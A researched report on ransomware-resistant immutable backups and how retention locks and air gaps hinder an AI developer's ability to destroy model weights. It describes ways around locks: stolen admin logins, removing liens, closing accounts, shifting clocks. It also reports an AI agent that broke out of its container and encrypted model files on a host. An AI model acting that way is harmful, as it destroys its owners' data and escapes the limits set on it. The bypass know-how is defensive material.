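# Ransomware-proof immutable backups and the ability to destroy model weights

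## Model weights, ransomware and the attack on backups

An immutable backup is a copy of data that nobody, including the owner's administrators, can alter or delete before a set date. Organizations keep such copies mainly to defend against ransomware attacks, in which an attacker encrypts or deletes data and demands payment for its return. AI developers have the same reason to keep them, because a trained model is a set of files that an attacker can encrypt or delete. But a developer may one day need to make every copy of a model unrecoverable at short notice, because the model has turned out to be dangerous, thieves are about to reach it, or a court has ordered its destruction. If one of those copies is an immutable backup, the developer can't delete it before the set date.

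AI developers publish little about how they back up their models. Most of what outsiders know comes from research on training systems, incident reports and general data storage practice.

### Weights and checkpoints

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. The research organization RAND (2024) cited training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model costs far less, under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) by the estimate RAND used. A thief needs only the weights, computing power and the model's architecture to run the model, and RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

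A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights during or after training, often with the extra state needed to resume. Developers save checkpoints because machines fail often, and without one a run would have to start over after each failure. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's record of training Llama 3, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected failures, or nearly eight a day. *BitSnap* (2025) gives a rate of eight crashes a day for Llama 3.1 and two a day for OPT, an older Meta model.

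Checkpoints are much larger than the weights alone. Training usually computes with 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, but also keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight so that very small adjustments are not lost to rounding. The optimizer, which turns each error into an adjustment, also stores its own data. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients (the direction and size of the suggested change) and one of their squares. For a model of one trillion parameters, the calculation used by Han and colleagues gives the following result.

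| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size at one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's two averages, 4 bytes each | 8 | 8 TB |
| Full checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB |

The 2 TB of weights are enough to run the model, but according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a training run cannot restart successfully without the optimizer state, which makes up most of the checkpoint. A thief who only wants to run the model therefore needs just a seventh of the data the developer has to save. The count of 14 bytes per parameter is one of several conventions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts 12 bytes, leaving out the 16-bit weights because software can recompute them from the master copy, and gives about 840 GB for a model of 70 billion parameters. On that count, the trillion-parameter checkpoint would be 12 TB.

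One training run produces many checkpoints. If a developer kept one full 14 TB checkpoint a day for 90 days, they would take up 1,260 TB. The copies also sit in several places. In the system that Han and colleagues built, each machine holds small, frequent updates in its own memory, a neighbouring machine holds a second set, and full checkpoints go at longer intervals to remote storage, which survives the loss of a whole rack. The system clears the copies in memory only once the matching full checkpoint is safe in remote storage. This is a research prototype tested on models of up to 40 billion parameters, so it may not match what leading developers run. Han and colleagues also report that existing training systems generally treat remote storage as the last resort for recovery, and that each processor saves its own fragment, or shard, of the checkpoint. A checkpoint is therefore a large collection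 of files, and anyone who wants to destroy it has to find them all.

### Encryption and keys

Encryption scrambles data with a key, a secret number, so that only someone with the right key can read it again. AES-256, a standard method for bulk data, uses a 32-byte key, without which a 14 TB checkpoint is unusable. Large systems use many such data keys and encrypt them with a wrapping key, which is used only to encrypt other keys. They can then store the encrypted data keys beside the data, and only the wrapping key needs close protection. It is usually kept in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that generates keys and uses them internally, so software can have the device decrypt a data key without getting access to the wrapping key. This protects the data if a disk is stolen, but not if an intruder has taken over an account with permission to use the key. It also doesn't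 stop anyone from deleting the data or encrypting it a second time.

Ransomware uses the same two layers of encryption. It encrypts the victim's files with a fast key like the one above, then encrypts that key with the attacker's public key. Only the matching private key can decrypt the file key, and the attacker keeps it and offers to sell it.

### How an attack unfolds

Ransomware attackers encrypt files late in the attack. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. In a third of them, the intruders got in through a confirmed or suspected software vulnerability, most often in a firewall or a VPN (the gateway for remote staff). Once inside, intruders commonly created or took over privileged accounts and moved from machine to machine, using Windows' built-in remote-desktop feature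 in about 85% of cases. Some searched for backup scripts and password managers. In 77% of the intrusions they stole data, or probably did, up from 57% in 2024. Many deleted backups and snapshots (frozen images of a disk at one moment) before encrypting. One intruder opened the victim's backup management server and used it to delete the backup volumes.

Attackers target backups because a victim with a good backup can restore its files and has much less reason to pay. According to figures quoted by Sadayappan and colleagues, the share of victims who pay hit a record low at the end of 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) uses the term "recovery denial" for the attackers' response, which is to map where the backups are, delete them systematically, and leave the victim to pay or rebuild. Both publications draw on Mandiant's caseload, so they count as one body of evidence,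 but it is first-hand evidence from people called in to respond to the attacks.

Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) traces one such attack on a large company from start to finish. The criminal group Storm-0501 found an account with the highest administrative role and no second login factor, reset the password, and made itself owner of everything the company kept in the affected part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. It surveyed the data stores, the backups and the protections on both. It then copied the data out and began deleting snapshots, restore points, backup containers and whole storage accounts.

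Some deletions failed because the company had put locks and immutability policies on the data. The group used its administrator access to remove many of those protections and continued deleting. Compliance mode, the strict form of retention lock, is designed to stop even administrators from removing such protections. Where the attackers still could not delete the data, they created a new encryption key in the victim's own cloud account, encrypted the data with it and deleted the key.

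Deleting the key was a weaker attack than it looks, because Azure by default keeps a deleted key recoverable for 90 days. A victim who notices in time can restore the key and read the data again. But a developer might also delete a key to destroy its own weights in a hurry, and the weights would then remain recoverable for the same 90 days.

### How often backups fall

It is hard to know how often attackers succeed against backups, partly because the companies that count these attacks tend to sell protection against them. Veeam's *From Risk to Resilience* (2025) surveyed 1,300 organizations, 900 of which had suffered a ransomware attack involving encryption or data theft in the previous 12 months. Attackers targeted the backup repositories of 89% of organizations (presumably 89% of the victims) and altered or deleted 34% of the repositories on average, leaving about two thirds intact. Veeam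 sells backup software, so it has an interest in the 89% figure being high.

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 2,158 victims by the research firm Vanson Bourne. Sophos, which sells security software, paid for the survey. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of cases. Restoring from backups was still the most common way for these 1,214 victims to recover data; 66% did so, up from 54% a year earlier, while 48% paid the ransom and got data back (some did both).

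A third survey, by contrast, found that recovery was getting worse. *Ransomware attacks rise as backup recovery worsens* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a study of 700 respondents by the analyst firm Omdia and Object First, a seller of immutable backup storage. Only 39% of the organizations hit had recovered at least three quarters of their data, down from 57% the year before. The two trends can both be true. A victim that restores a third of its files from backup counts as a success in the Sophos figure and as a failure in Omdia's, and Omdia sampled larger organizations. The three surveys show that attackers routinely target backups, but they are little evidence of how a store of model weights would fare, because none gives figures for AI developers, whose checkpoints are far larger than most office data.

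### Losing weights and failing to destroy them

At least one ransomware program now specifically targets model files. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described ENCFORGE, which searches for about 180 file types, including the common formats for checkpoints, vector databases and training datasets. The attacker was an AI agent. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agent entered through a known vulnerability in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and landed in a container, a walled-off section of the server. After its first attempt to download the ransomware failed, it ran through six scripts in under five and a half minutes, broke out of the container and encrypted files on the host server. The ransomware covered every model variant on the shared storage in one pass.

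Sysdig found no function in ENCFORGE for copying data out and no site for publishing it, so the victim's only problem was data loss. A backup restores the last clean snapshot, and the victim loses only the training done since then, which Sysdig valued at $75,000 to $500,000 per model. If the training data was on the same machine, the victim has to reconstruct it before retraining. This is one vendor's account of one server, and the sums are far smaller than what a frontier model costs to train. Still, the clear remedy is to make copies more often and keep more of them where the attacker cannot reach them.

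Backups can restore lost data, but they don't help against theft. In October 2026, criminals got into development machines at Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, through an outside cloud provider and took datasets and other AI-related data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). When model weights are stolen, the harm continues after the break-in, because the thief can run the model without restrictions or monitoring for as long as the files exist. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

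A developer can destroy only the copies of its model weights that it still controls, and this keeps the weights from others only if no one has already taken a copy. A developer can lose a checkpoint it needs, or it can decide to destroy one that would be dangerous in other hands and still have data left in a snapshot, shard or locked backup. The backup industry focuses almost entirely on the first problem. RAND's study covers the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, but not their availability.

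Keeping more copies of the weights lowers the risk of losing them all but raises the risk of theft. If a developer holds *n* copies, and each independently has a chance *p* of being lost in a given year and a chance *q* of being stolen, the chance of losing every copy is *p*ⁿ and the chance that a thief gets at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *p* is 10% and *q* is 1%, figures chosen only for illustration, a single copy carries a 10% chance of total loss and a 1% chance of theft. With three copies, the chance of total loss falls to 0.1% and the chance of theft rises to about 3%. Going to five copies lowers the chance of total loss by less than another 0.1 percentage points and raises the chance of theft to nearly 5%. The chance that a deletion fails grows in the same way as the chance of theft, since each extra copy is one more place where it can fail. This is why security advice for weights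 favours holding few copies.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the copies are independent. Storm-0501 needed only one administrator's account to reach the snapshots, restore points and backup containers. If a single login can delete all five copies, the developer effectively has one copy against ransomware, yet a thief can still steal any of the five, and whoever carries out a destruction order must still find them all. Extra copies help against such an attacker only if there is at least one that the login cannot delete.

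## What a retention lock prevents and where it fails

A retention lock is a rule in the storage system that prevents an attacker with a stolen administrator login from deleting a backup copy. The strictest locks stop every user from deleting or overwriting a file until a set date, which nobody can bring forward. Weaker locks exempt certain users or last only until someone lifts them.

A retention lock does not stop anyone with permission to read a checkpoint from copying it, so it does not prevent the theft of weights. It also protects only the stored file, not the account that holds the file, the key that encrypts it or the clock used to check whether the retention date has passed. Most ways around a lock involve one of these three.

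### Amazon S3 Object Lock

Amazon S3 is the main storage service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. It stores files, called objects, in containers called buckets. Its retention lock is called Object Lock. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock*, backup companies such as Rubrik, Commvault and Veeam use Object Lock in their products.

Object Lock works only in a bucket with versioning switched on. When someone uploads a file under a name already in use, S3 keeps both files as separate versions and treats the newer one as current. Each lock applies to a single version, not to the file name. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* gives the example of a file 15 days into a 30-day lock when a user uploads a new file with the same name and a 60-day lock. The upload succeeds and the new version is locked for 60 days, while the old version's lock still expires in 15. An attacker with permission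 to upload can therefore make a garbage file the current version of a checkpoint, but the genuine version remains in the bucket.

Each locked version carries a retain-until date. The person or program uploading the file can set the date, or the bucket can have a default duration, which S3 adds to the time of upload. A date set on the upload overrides the default, so a bucket with a 90-day default can still contain files locked for one day or for ten years. The owner can prevent this with a bucket policy that fixes the shortest and longest periods allowed. If a developer saves one checkpoint a day into a bucket with a 30-day default, about 30 checkpoints are locked at any time. At 14 TB each, the size calculated earlier for a trillion-parameter model, that is 420 TB that nobody can clear, and the last checkpoint becomes deletable 30 days after the run ends. (S3 also offers an event hold, where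 the countdown starts only when someone releases the hold.)

Every retain-until date comes with one of two modes. In governance mode, S3 stops most users from deleting the file or changing its lock, but lets those with a special bypass permission do either. The request must also include a line stating that it is meant to bypass the lock. AWS's web console adds this line by default, so it doesn't stop an administrator with the permission from deleting a locked file there by accident, or an intruder with that administrator's login from doing so on purpose. Governance mode therefore stops an intruder only if the bypass permission belongs to people whose accounts the intruder can't reach. Designs that require several approvers address this weakness.

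In compliance mode, no user can delete or overwrite a locked version, switch it to governance mode or shorten its retention period. This includes the root user, the login that owns the AWS account. Users can still extend the period. AWS suggests testing a retention period in governance mode before using it in compliance mode.

A legal hold has no expiry date. It blocks deletion as firmly as compliance mode until someone removes it, but any user with permission to place holds can also remove them, so an intruder needs only that permission to lift one. Holds and retention dates are independent, and S3 allows a version to be deleted only when neither applies, so a file under a hold stays locked even if its retention date passes during a lawsuit.

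S3 treats a request to delete a specific version of a file as a permanent deletion, and rejects it with an "access denied" error if that version is locked. If the request gives only the file's name, S3 reports success but removes nothing. It adds a delete marker, an empty entry that becomes the current version. Later requests for the file by name fail as if it had been deleted, but the locked version is intact, and anyone with the right permission can retrieve it by its version ID.

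After a ransomware attack, the victim can remove the delete markers to recover the files. The same markers can mislead a developer who is trying to destroy a checkpoint. A script could delete several thousand shards by name and report success for every one while all the weights remain in the bucket. The developer would discover this only by listing the versions in the bucket, not just the current files.

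### Azure's and Google's locks

Azure applies an immutability policy to a container (its equivalent of a bucket) or to a single version of a file, for between one day and 400 years. A new policy starts unlocked for testing, and an administrator can still shorten or delete it. Locking it is a separate, irreversible step. After that, nobody can delete the policy or shorten its period, though the owner can extend it, up to five times for a container. Microsoft advises customers to lock a policy within about 24 hours. Its documentation is inconsistent about what an unlocked policy does. The overview says unlocked policies block deletions and overwrites just as locked ones do, but *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* warns that they give no protection against deletion. An unlocked policy probably blocks a simple delete request but does not stop an administrator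 who removes the policy first. Either way, it does not protect against an intruder with administrator rights.

Google's Bucket Lock sets a minimum age that files in a bucket must reach before they can be deleted, including files that were there before the policy. Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock* gives the example of a one-year policy on a bucket with two files. The file uploaded a month ago stays locked for another 11 months, while the owner can delete the two-year-old file at once. As on Azure, the owner can change or remove the policy before locking it, but can only lengthen the retention period afterwards. If a key in Google's key management service encrypts files in a locked bucket, Google refuses to destroy that version of the key until the files' retention periods have ended, so a developer could not get round the lock on a checkpoint by destroying such a key.

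### Rules written for stockbrokers

Locks that stop even the owner from deleting data come from US securities law. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or themselves, to keep business records, many for three years. Investigators use those records to detect fraud, so the firm that owns them may have a reason to delete them.

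In 1993 the SEC proposed letting firms keep records on optical disks, on which a laser burned a permanent pattern into a metallic film. This technology was called "write once, read many", or WORM. The final rule, published in 1997 as *Reporting Requirements for Brokers or Dealers*, allowed any electronic medium that kept records in a form nobody could rewrite or erase.

Ordinary magnetic disks are rewritable, so firms asked whether they could use software to prevent records from being erased. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) allowed this if the system had built-in codes that blocked every deletion until the retention period ended. Passwords and approval procedures did not qualify, because they only reduce the risk that someone deletes a record. Digital fingerprints did not qualify either, because they reveal that someone has altered a record but do not preserve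 the original. In 2019 the SEC added that software could be enough without special hardware.

The 2003 distinction fits the two S3 modes well, since compliance mode prevents deletion and governance mode only reduces the risk of it. By the SEC's standard, a system in which five executives must approve a deletion would not count as WORM storage either, because the five could still agree to delete. The SEC also thought it prudent for storage systems to keep records permanently if they had no expiry date. That default is sensible for trading records but bad for model checkpoints, because any checkpoint saved without an expiry date could never be deleted.

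By 2022 many brokers were running WORM archives only to satisfy the rule. They worked from live systems, and SEC examiners usually requested records from those systems too, turning to the WORM archive only if they suspected tampering. SEC (2022) therefore added an alternative. A firm may now keep records in an ordinary system if it also keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, including who made it, if a person did. The trail must let the firm re-create the original record. Trade associations had asked for a looser standard of "appropriate systems and controls", which the SEC rejected because it did not specify a testable result. Firms had to comply with the amended rule from May 3, 2023, according to SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023).

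The audit trail is more flexible than WORM storage, but it doesn't help an owner who needs to destroy data, because the system must be able to restore whatever a user deletes. The rule doesn't apply to model weights, so an AI developer that uses compliance mode for its checkpoints is choosing a restriction meant for firms that might destroy evidence. Compliance mode protects against ransomware by blocking deletion even by administrators, since a storage system can't distinguish an administrator from an intruder with the administrator's login.

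AWS, Microsoft and Google all cite assessments by one consulting firm, Cohasset Associates, as evidence that their locks meet the SEC's standard. Cohasset's *Google Cloud Storage Compliance Assessment* (2023) concludes that no user or administrator can shorten or remove Google's retention controls in locked mode. Google commissioned the assessment, and Cohasset based it on discussions, manuals and other documents. It is an expert opinion on the lock's design, not an attempt to break the lock.

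### What the Storm-0501 attackers could and could not remove

The attack that Microsoft described in August 2025 tested several of these protections against an intruder with full administrative control. The victim's subsidiaries ran separate Azure environments. According to Microsoft, the Storm-0501 group first tried to sign in as several privileged users, but was blocked by a required second login factor and other access rules. It then moved to another of the company's environments, where it found an unprotected administrator account and used it to take over.

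Resource locks and immutability policies blocked some of the group's deletions. Resource locks guard against accidents, and an owner can remove them. The group removed a number of both, but some of the immutability policies held.

Microsoft does not explain why the group could delete some policies but not others. According to Microsoft's documentation, nobody can delete a locked policy. If that is accurate, the policies the group deleted were unlocked, and the ones that remained were probably locked. The victim may have lost data because someone set up a policy but never took the second step of locking it.

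Encrypting the remaining data with a new key achieved little at first, because Azure automatically decrypts data for users with the right permissions, which the company still had. The group therefore deleted the key. An immutability policy protects files but not keys, so if the deletion had been final, the company would have had files that nobody could delete or read. The files remained recoverable because the key vault had a 90-day recovery period for deleted keys, called soft delete.

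The group then used a compromised employee account to demand a ransom over Microsoft Teams. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Actor Deletes Data and Backups Post-Exfiltration on Azure* reports that Sherrod DeGrippo, Microsoft's director of threat intelligence strategy, expects other attackers to adopt the technique. The prediction is based on one campaign, and Microsoft sells protection against such attacks, but the technique needs no special malware, only an administrator's login and the cloud's own features.

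### Closing the cloud account

AWS acknowledges one way to delete a file in compliance mode before its retention date, by deleting the whole account. Customers can reopen a closed account for 90 days, but nobody can access its contents until they do. After 90 days, AWS permanently closes the account and deletes its contents. Only the root user can close a standalone account. If a company groups its accounts under a central one, an administrator in the central account can close the others, including one that holds only locked backups.

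An attacker who closes the backup account does not destroy anything immediately, because the victim can have it reopened within 90 days, provided AWS receives any outstanding balance within 30 days of the closure. The victim would easily notice a closed account, so this is a fairly weak attack. It is also a slow way for a developer to destroy weights. Closing the account shortens the wait to about 90 days for a checkpoint with 300 days left on its lock, but if only 60 days remain, it is quicker to let the lock expire and then delete the file. Closing the account also deletes everything else in it, so this option is realistic only if the account holds nothing but the locked checkpoints.

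Azure blocks the deletion of a storage account that holds files under an active locked policy. But if the customer stops paying, Microsoft applies the data retention terms in its contract instead of the policy, so even a 400-year lock depends on someone continuing to pay for the storage.

Google groups buckets into projects. When an owner locks a bucket's retention policy, Google automatically puts a lien on the project, which prevents anyone from deleting the project. But anyone with the project's owner role can remove the lien. Cohasset Associates include a matching condition in their findings, that Google protects a locked bucket from deletion only while its project exists. An intruder with the owner role could therefore delete locked data by removing the lien and then deleting the project.

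### Setting the clock forward

A retention lock expires when the storage system's clock passes the retain-until date. If an attacker moves the clock forward 30 days, a 30-day lock expires at once. Customers can't set the clock in a public cloud, so this is mainly a problem for organizations that run their own backup storage. Continuity Software's *Hardening Enterprise Backups* (2025) gives changing the clock as an example of how attackers can delete supposedly immutable data from a badly configured device.

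A retention lock's protection depends on which clock an attacker can change. In *Veeam Security*, Croci asked on Veeam's user forum whether moving the backup server's clock forward by two weeks would let someone delete backups with 14-day retention. A Veeam product manager replied that the backup server's clock was irrelevant because the lock uses the clock of the device that stores the files. This helps only if the two machines have different administrators and the attacker can't influence both.

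The attacker may not need to log in to the storage device. Most computers correct their clocks against a time server on the network, so whoever controls that server, or can tamper with its messages, can give the device a false date. Veeam describes a setting that limits how fast the device's clock may move, which would stretch a false jump of several weeks over months or years. Veeam's software also records the time from the operating system and the machine's hardware clock every ten minutes and adds up any unexplained movement. According to a copy of Veeam's support note on BugZero, once the total exceeds 24 hours, the software stops changing the locks on existing or new backups until an administrator resets it.

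When the clock looks wrong, the software keeps everything locked. That is the right choice against ransomware, but a clock fault can then block deletions the owner is entitled to make.

### Destroying the disks, and the people who run them

A software lock does not protect the disk itself, so fire, flood or an industrial shredder will destroy a locked copy as easily as any other. The SEC never relied on WORM storage to prevent physical loss, and since 1997 its rule has also required a duplicate of each record. The SEC explains that, under the 2022 amendments, a firm can meet that requirement with a backup system or another form of redundancy.

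A developer that owns its storage can get around its own compliance lock by physically destroying the disks, provided it knows which ones hold the checkpoint and accepts losing everything else on them. A cloud customer can't do this because the disks are in the provider's buildings, they also hold other customers' data, and the customer can't tell which ones contain its files.

Whether the provider's own staff can bypass the lock is harder to assess. AWS's statement that no user can delete a file in compliance mode covers users of the customer's account, not the engineers who maintain the storage software. When a customer runs its own backup servers, the people who maintain them clearly can bypass the lock. Veeam's *How Immutability Works* claims that its locked backups survive a break-in through the backup software or the time server. But the same page tells customers with manually configured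 servers to log in with root privileges, meaning full control of the machine, to carry out storage operations. Someone with that control can change the software that enforces the lock.

A cloud provider presumably has employees in a similar position, and customers can't inspect the internal controls that restrain them. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on compliance mode for protection against a malicious insider at the provider or a government that can compel the provider to act.

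A developer shouldn't count on those employees for help, either. Saini (2025) asked on Microsoft's support forum how to delete data under a locked policy, in a post titled *how to delete a Immutable blob storage which is delete-protected*. A moderator working for Microsoft replied that the only option was to wait for the retention period to end. One forum answer doesn't prove that Microsoft would refuse a court order, but a developer that needs to delete a checkpoint within hours would have to negotiate an exception that the service was built not to allow.

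### Locking a copy that is already bad

A lock preserves whatever is in the file, so if an attacker tampers with the weights or encrypts them before the backup runs, the damaged copy is protected just as a good one would be. The SEC requires electronic record systems to check automatically that they have captured each record completely and accurately. For a checkpoint, this can be done by comparing checksums (short codes calculated from a file's contents). The comparison catches an incomplete upload, but not weights that were damaged before the backup, because the copy still matches its source. To find out whether a locked checkpoint is usable, the developer has to load it and test the model.

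Older locked versions help only if they last until someone notices the problem. Veeam describes a case in which a company keeps backups for 30 days but locks them for only three. On the second day of the month, an intruder changes the retention setting to one day. The lock prevents the intruder from deleting the older files immediately, but they disappear from the list of available backups, and the software is set to discard them once the lock expires. When the company tries to restore its data on the fifth, the lock has expired and the backups are gone.

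The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints. Suppose a developer saves one every day and locks each for 30 days, and an attacker starts corrupting the weights just after the checkpoint on day 0. The lock on that last clean copy expires on day 30. If the developer discovers the corruption on day 40, every checkpoint still under lock is corrupted, and the clean copies survive only if neither the attacker nor a routine clean-up has deleted them. A 90-day lock would have protected the last clean copy for another 50 days after the discovery. It would also have prevented the developer from deleting any dangerous checkpoint from the same run for 90 days after it was saved.

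## Offline and air-gapped copies

A retention lock leaves a backup connected to the network and relies on the storage system to block deletion. An air gap protects a backup by disconnecting it. An ordinary backup tape has no protection against erasure, but while it sits on a shelf, an attacker on the network can't reach it, even by stealing an administrator login, falsifying a clock or closing a cloud account. The owner can destroy an offline copy at any time, without waiting for a retention lock to expire, but someone has to fetch it first.

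*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as a separation between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only when a person moves it by hand, for example by carrying a disk from one to the other. Several products now sold as air gaps meet neither condition.

### Official guidance

The *#StopRansomware Guide* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends keeping offline, encrypted backups and testing them regularly. *Ransomware Risk Management* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, is slightly less strict. It recommends keeping one copy either offline or otherwise out of the attacker's reach, so a well-configured cloud copy could qualify.

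A more detailed NIST draft from July 2026, *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), recommends an air gap around the recovery copies of sensitive data. It describes a strict form, with full physical and network separation, and a looser one, in which the storage system opens its data ports only for a limited time to copy new data from the live systems. A port that opens for one hour a day is reachable only 4% of the time, but an intruder who stays longer than a day, as many do, will be there for at least one opening.

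An air-gapped copy may already be corrupted when it is taken offline. Some attackers corrupt backups and then wait until every good copy is too old to be useful, so Chandramouli and Hibbard advise keeping recovery copies much longer than ordinary backups. This longer retention leaves a developer with more tapes to find if it has to destroy a model.

### Tape, vaults and WORM tape

Tape suits offline storage because the cartridges are cheap and portable. A cartridge in the common LTO-9 format holds 18 TB before compression, enough for the 14 TB checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model. A drive writes up to 400 MB a second, so copying the checkpoint takes about ten hours.

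Tape is not automatically offline, though. Large organizations keep cartridges in a tape library, a cabinet in which a robot loads them into drives on command from the backup software. An intruder who controls that software can have the robot load a cartridge and then overwrite it. Horison's *Tape Air Gap Anchors Security Ecosystem* (2023), published on the website of the tape maker Fujifilm, describes a remedy in which an operator pulls a magazine of tapes partway out by hand, so that the robot can't pick them up but its scanner can still read their barcodes. Administrators can then check that the tapes are present, but nobody can load one without going to the machine.

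Other owners move the tapes to a vault in another building, often one run by an outside company. Iron Mountain's *Offsite Tape Vaulting and Managed Services* markets this as a physical air gap. An unplugged hard disk in a safe works the same way. Either copy is only as recent as the last trip to the vault or safe. If a courier collects tapes once a week, a developer that loses its other copies could lose a week of training.

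WORM (write-once) tape protects an offline copy even when the cartridge is loaded in a drive. The drive recognizes the cartridge as write-once and will not overwrite or erase its data, and this protection does not expire. This helps if someone loads the cartridge by mistake or while an intruder controls the tape library. But the protection works only through the drive, so a person can still destroy the data with a shredder or a strong enough magnet. A developer that uses WORM tape therefore gives up only the option of overwriting.

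### Logical air gaps

Cloud customers have no access to the provider's disks, so providers sell them a logical air gap, which separates the backup with accounts and permissions. IBM's *What is an air gap?* describes logical and cloud air gaps as more practical but less secure than physical ones.

AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a product that stores backups in an account belonging to AWS, not the customer, and always locks them in compliance mode. The customer sets a minimum retention period of at least seven days. The customer can share the vault with another account and restore from there if an attack disables the account that owns the vault. If an intruder closes the owning account, designated approvers can still arrange a recovery until AWS permanently closes that account.

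The customer still creates and manages the vault through the same AWS console and commands as the systems it protects, and backups flow into it automatically. If the customer sends backups straight to the vault, AWS requires the vault to belong to the same account and region as the original data. AWS also holds the encryption key by default. The vault is therefore a retention lock in a separate account and does not meet Shirey's definition of an air gap.

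According to AWS, once a grace period has passed, even AWS can't alter or delete a vault locked in compliance mode while it contains backups. This claim goes further than AWS's statement about S3 Object Lock, though customers can't test it. If the claim is true, AWS couldn't help a developer who was ordered to destroy model weights backed up in such a vault.

Veeam sells a backup vault outside the customer's AWS account, so a stolen login to that account doesn't open it. But the vault is built on Amazon S3, so a serious failure at AWS could affect both the original and the backup. CISA suggests considering a second cloud provider in case an attack reaches every account at the first. A second provider adds little protection if one administrator keeps the passwords to both. Chandramouli and Hibbard would restrict access to one person, such as the chief security officer, or a very small group,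 with logins that they use for nothing else.

The designs differ most in how their owners can destroy a copy:

| Where the copy is | What a stolen administrator login can do | How the owner can destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage in compliance mode | Reach it but not delete it | Wait for the retention date |
| Logically air-gapped cloud vault | Perhaps reach it, but not delete it | Wait for the retention date, at least seven days after the backup |
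| Ordinary tape in a robotic library | Load and overwrite it | Overwrite or shred it at once |
| Ordinary tape in a vault | Nothing | Fetch it, then overwrite or shred it |
| WORM tape in a vault | Nothing | Fetch it, then shred or demagnetize it |

### Destroying one checkpoint on tape

The steps for destroying a checkpoint on tape come from general storage practice, not from AI developers. The developer has to find and retrieve every cartridge that holds part of the checkpoint, destroy the data and record the destruction.

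Finding tape copies of a checkpoint depends on the catalogue, the backup software's list of which file is on which tape. Deleting a checkpoint from the catalogue removes only the entry. The data stays on the tape until something overwrites it, and the cartridge becomes harder to find. For sensitive data, Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a separate inventory of every cartridge, with its location, owner, contents and encryption.

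The inventory has to be very accurate, because one checkpoint can occupy many tapes. Backup software may write to several drives at once to save time. If it spreads a checkpoint's shards over eight drives, they fill or partly fill eight cartridges, and a duplicate set at a second site brings the total to sixteen. If the inventory record for each cartridge has an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all sixteen are correct is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. Roughly one attempt in seven to destroy the checkpoint would therefore miss at least one tape.

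Retrieval time depends on the vault company's contract and couriers. If the company delivers on the next working day, a developer that requests its tapes on Friday evening gets them on Monday morning, about 60 hours later. Even with emergency delivery, where the contract includes it, someone has to find the right cartridges and transport them by vehicle. Moving the tapes also exposes them to theft when the developer may already be worried about it. The vault company could destroy the tapes on site instead, but the developer would have to trust the company's report that it had done so.

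A cartridge that holds only the weights can be shredded immediately. A shared one takes much longer to deal with. Tape is sequential, so a drive can't overwrite a file in the middle and leave the files after it readable. The developer has to copy everything it wants to keep onto a new cartridge, check the copy and then destroy the original. Reading a full LTO-9 cartridge takes 12.5 hours at top speed. If all sixteen cartridges are nearly full of other data, the copying takes about 200 hours with one pair of drives and 50 hours with four pairs. Even with four pairs, the copying and the weekend's wait for delivery take more than four and a half days in total, not far short of the seven-day minimum in AWS's vault.

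In an emergency the developer could shred all sixteen cartridges and accept the loss of the other data, unless the law requires it to keep some of that data. Chandramouli and Hibbard want organizations to make sure that destroying media doesn't breach a duty to preserve records. If a cartridge also holds evidence for a lawsuit, someone has to copy the evidence first. The developer can avoid most of this work by putting each checkpoint on its own cartridges from the start, though this leaves some tape unused.

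The last step is to record each cartridge's serial number and who destroyed it, when and how. Without this record, the developer may not be able to show later that a missing tape was destroyed.

### Tapes that went missing

In May 2016, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, could not confirm that a supplier had destroyed two tapes as scheduled (Commonwealth Bank, 2018). The tapes held names, addresses, account numbers and transactions from 2000 to early 2016 for 19.8 million accounts. ITPro's *Australian information watchdog slammed for keeping tight-lipped over lost banking data* identifies the supplier as Fuji Xerox, which was closing down a data storage centre. Nobody ever found the tapes or a certificate of their destruction.

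The bank hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate, and KPMG concluded that someone had most likely disposed of the tapes. The bank monitored the accounts and reported two years later that it had seen no sign of misuse. IAPP's *OAIC hits CBA with court enforceable undertaking after data protection shortcomings* quotes Australia's privacy commissioner as finding deficiencies in the bank's approach to retention and destruction. In June 2019 the bank gave the privacy regulator, the OAIC, a legally binding promise to improve.

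"Most likely" was acceptable for bank statements because the bank could watch the accounts for fraud, but a developer has no comparable way to watch for a missing copy of its weights.

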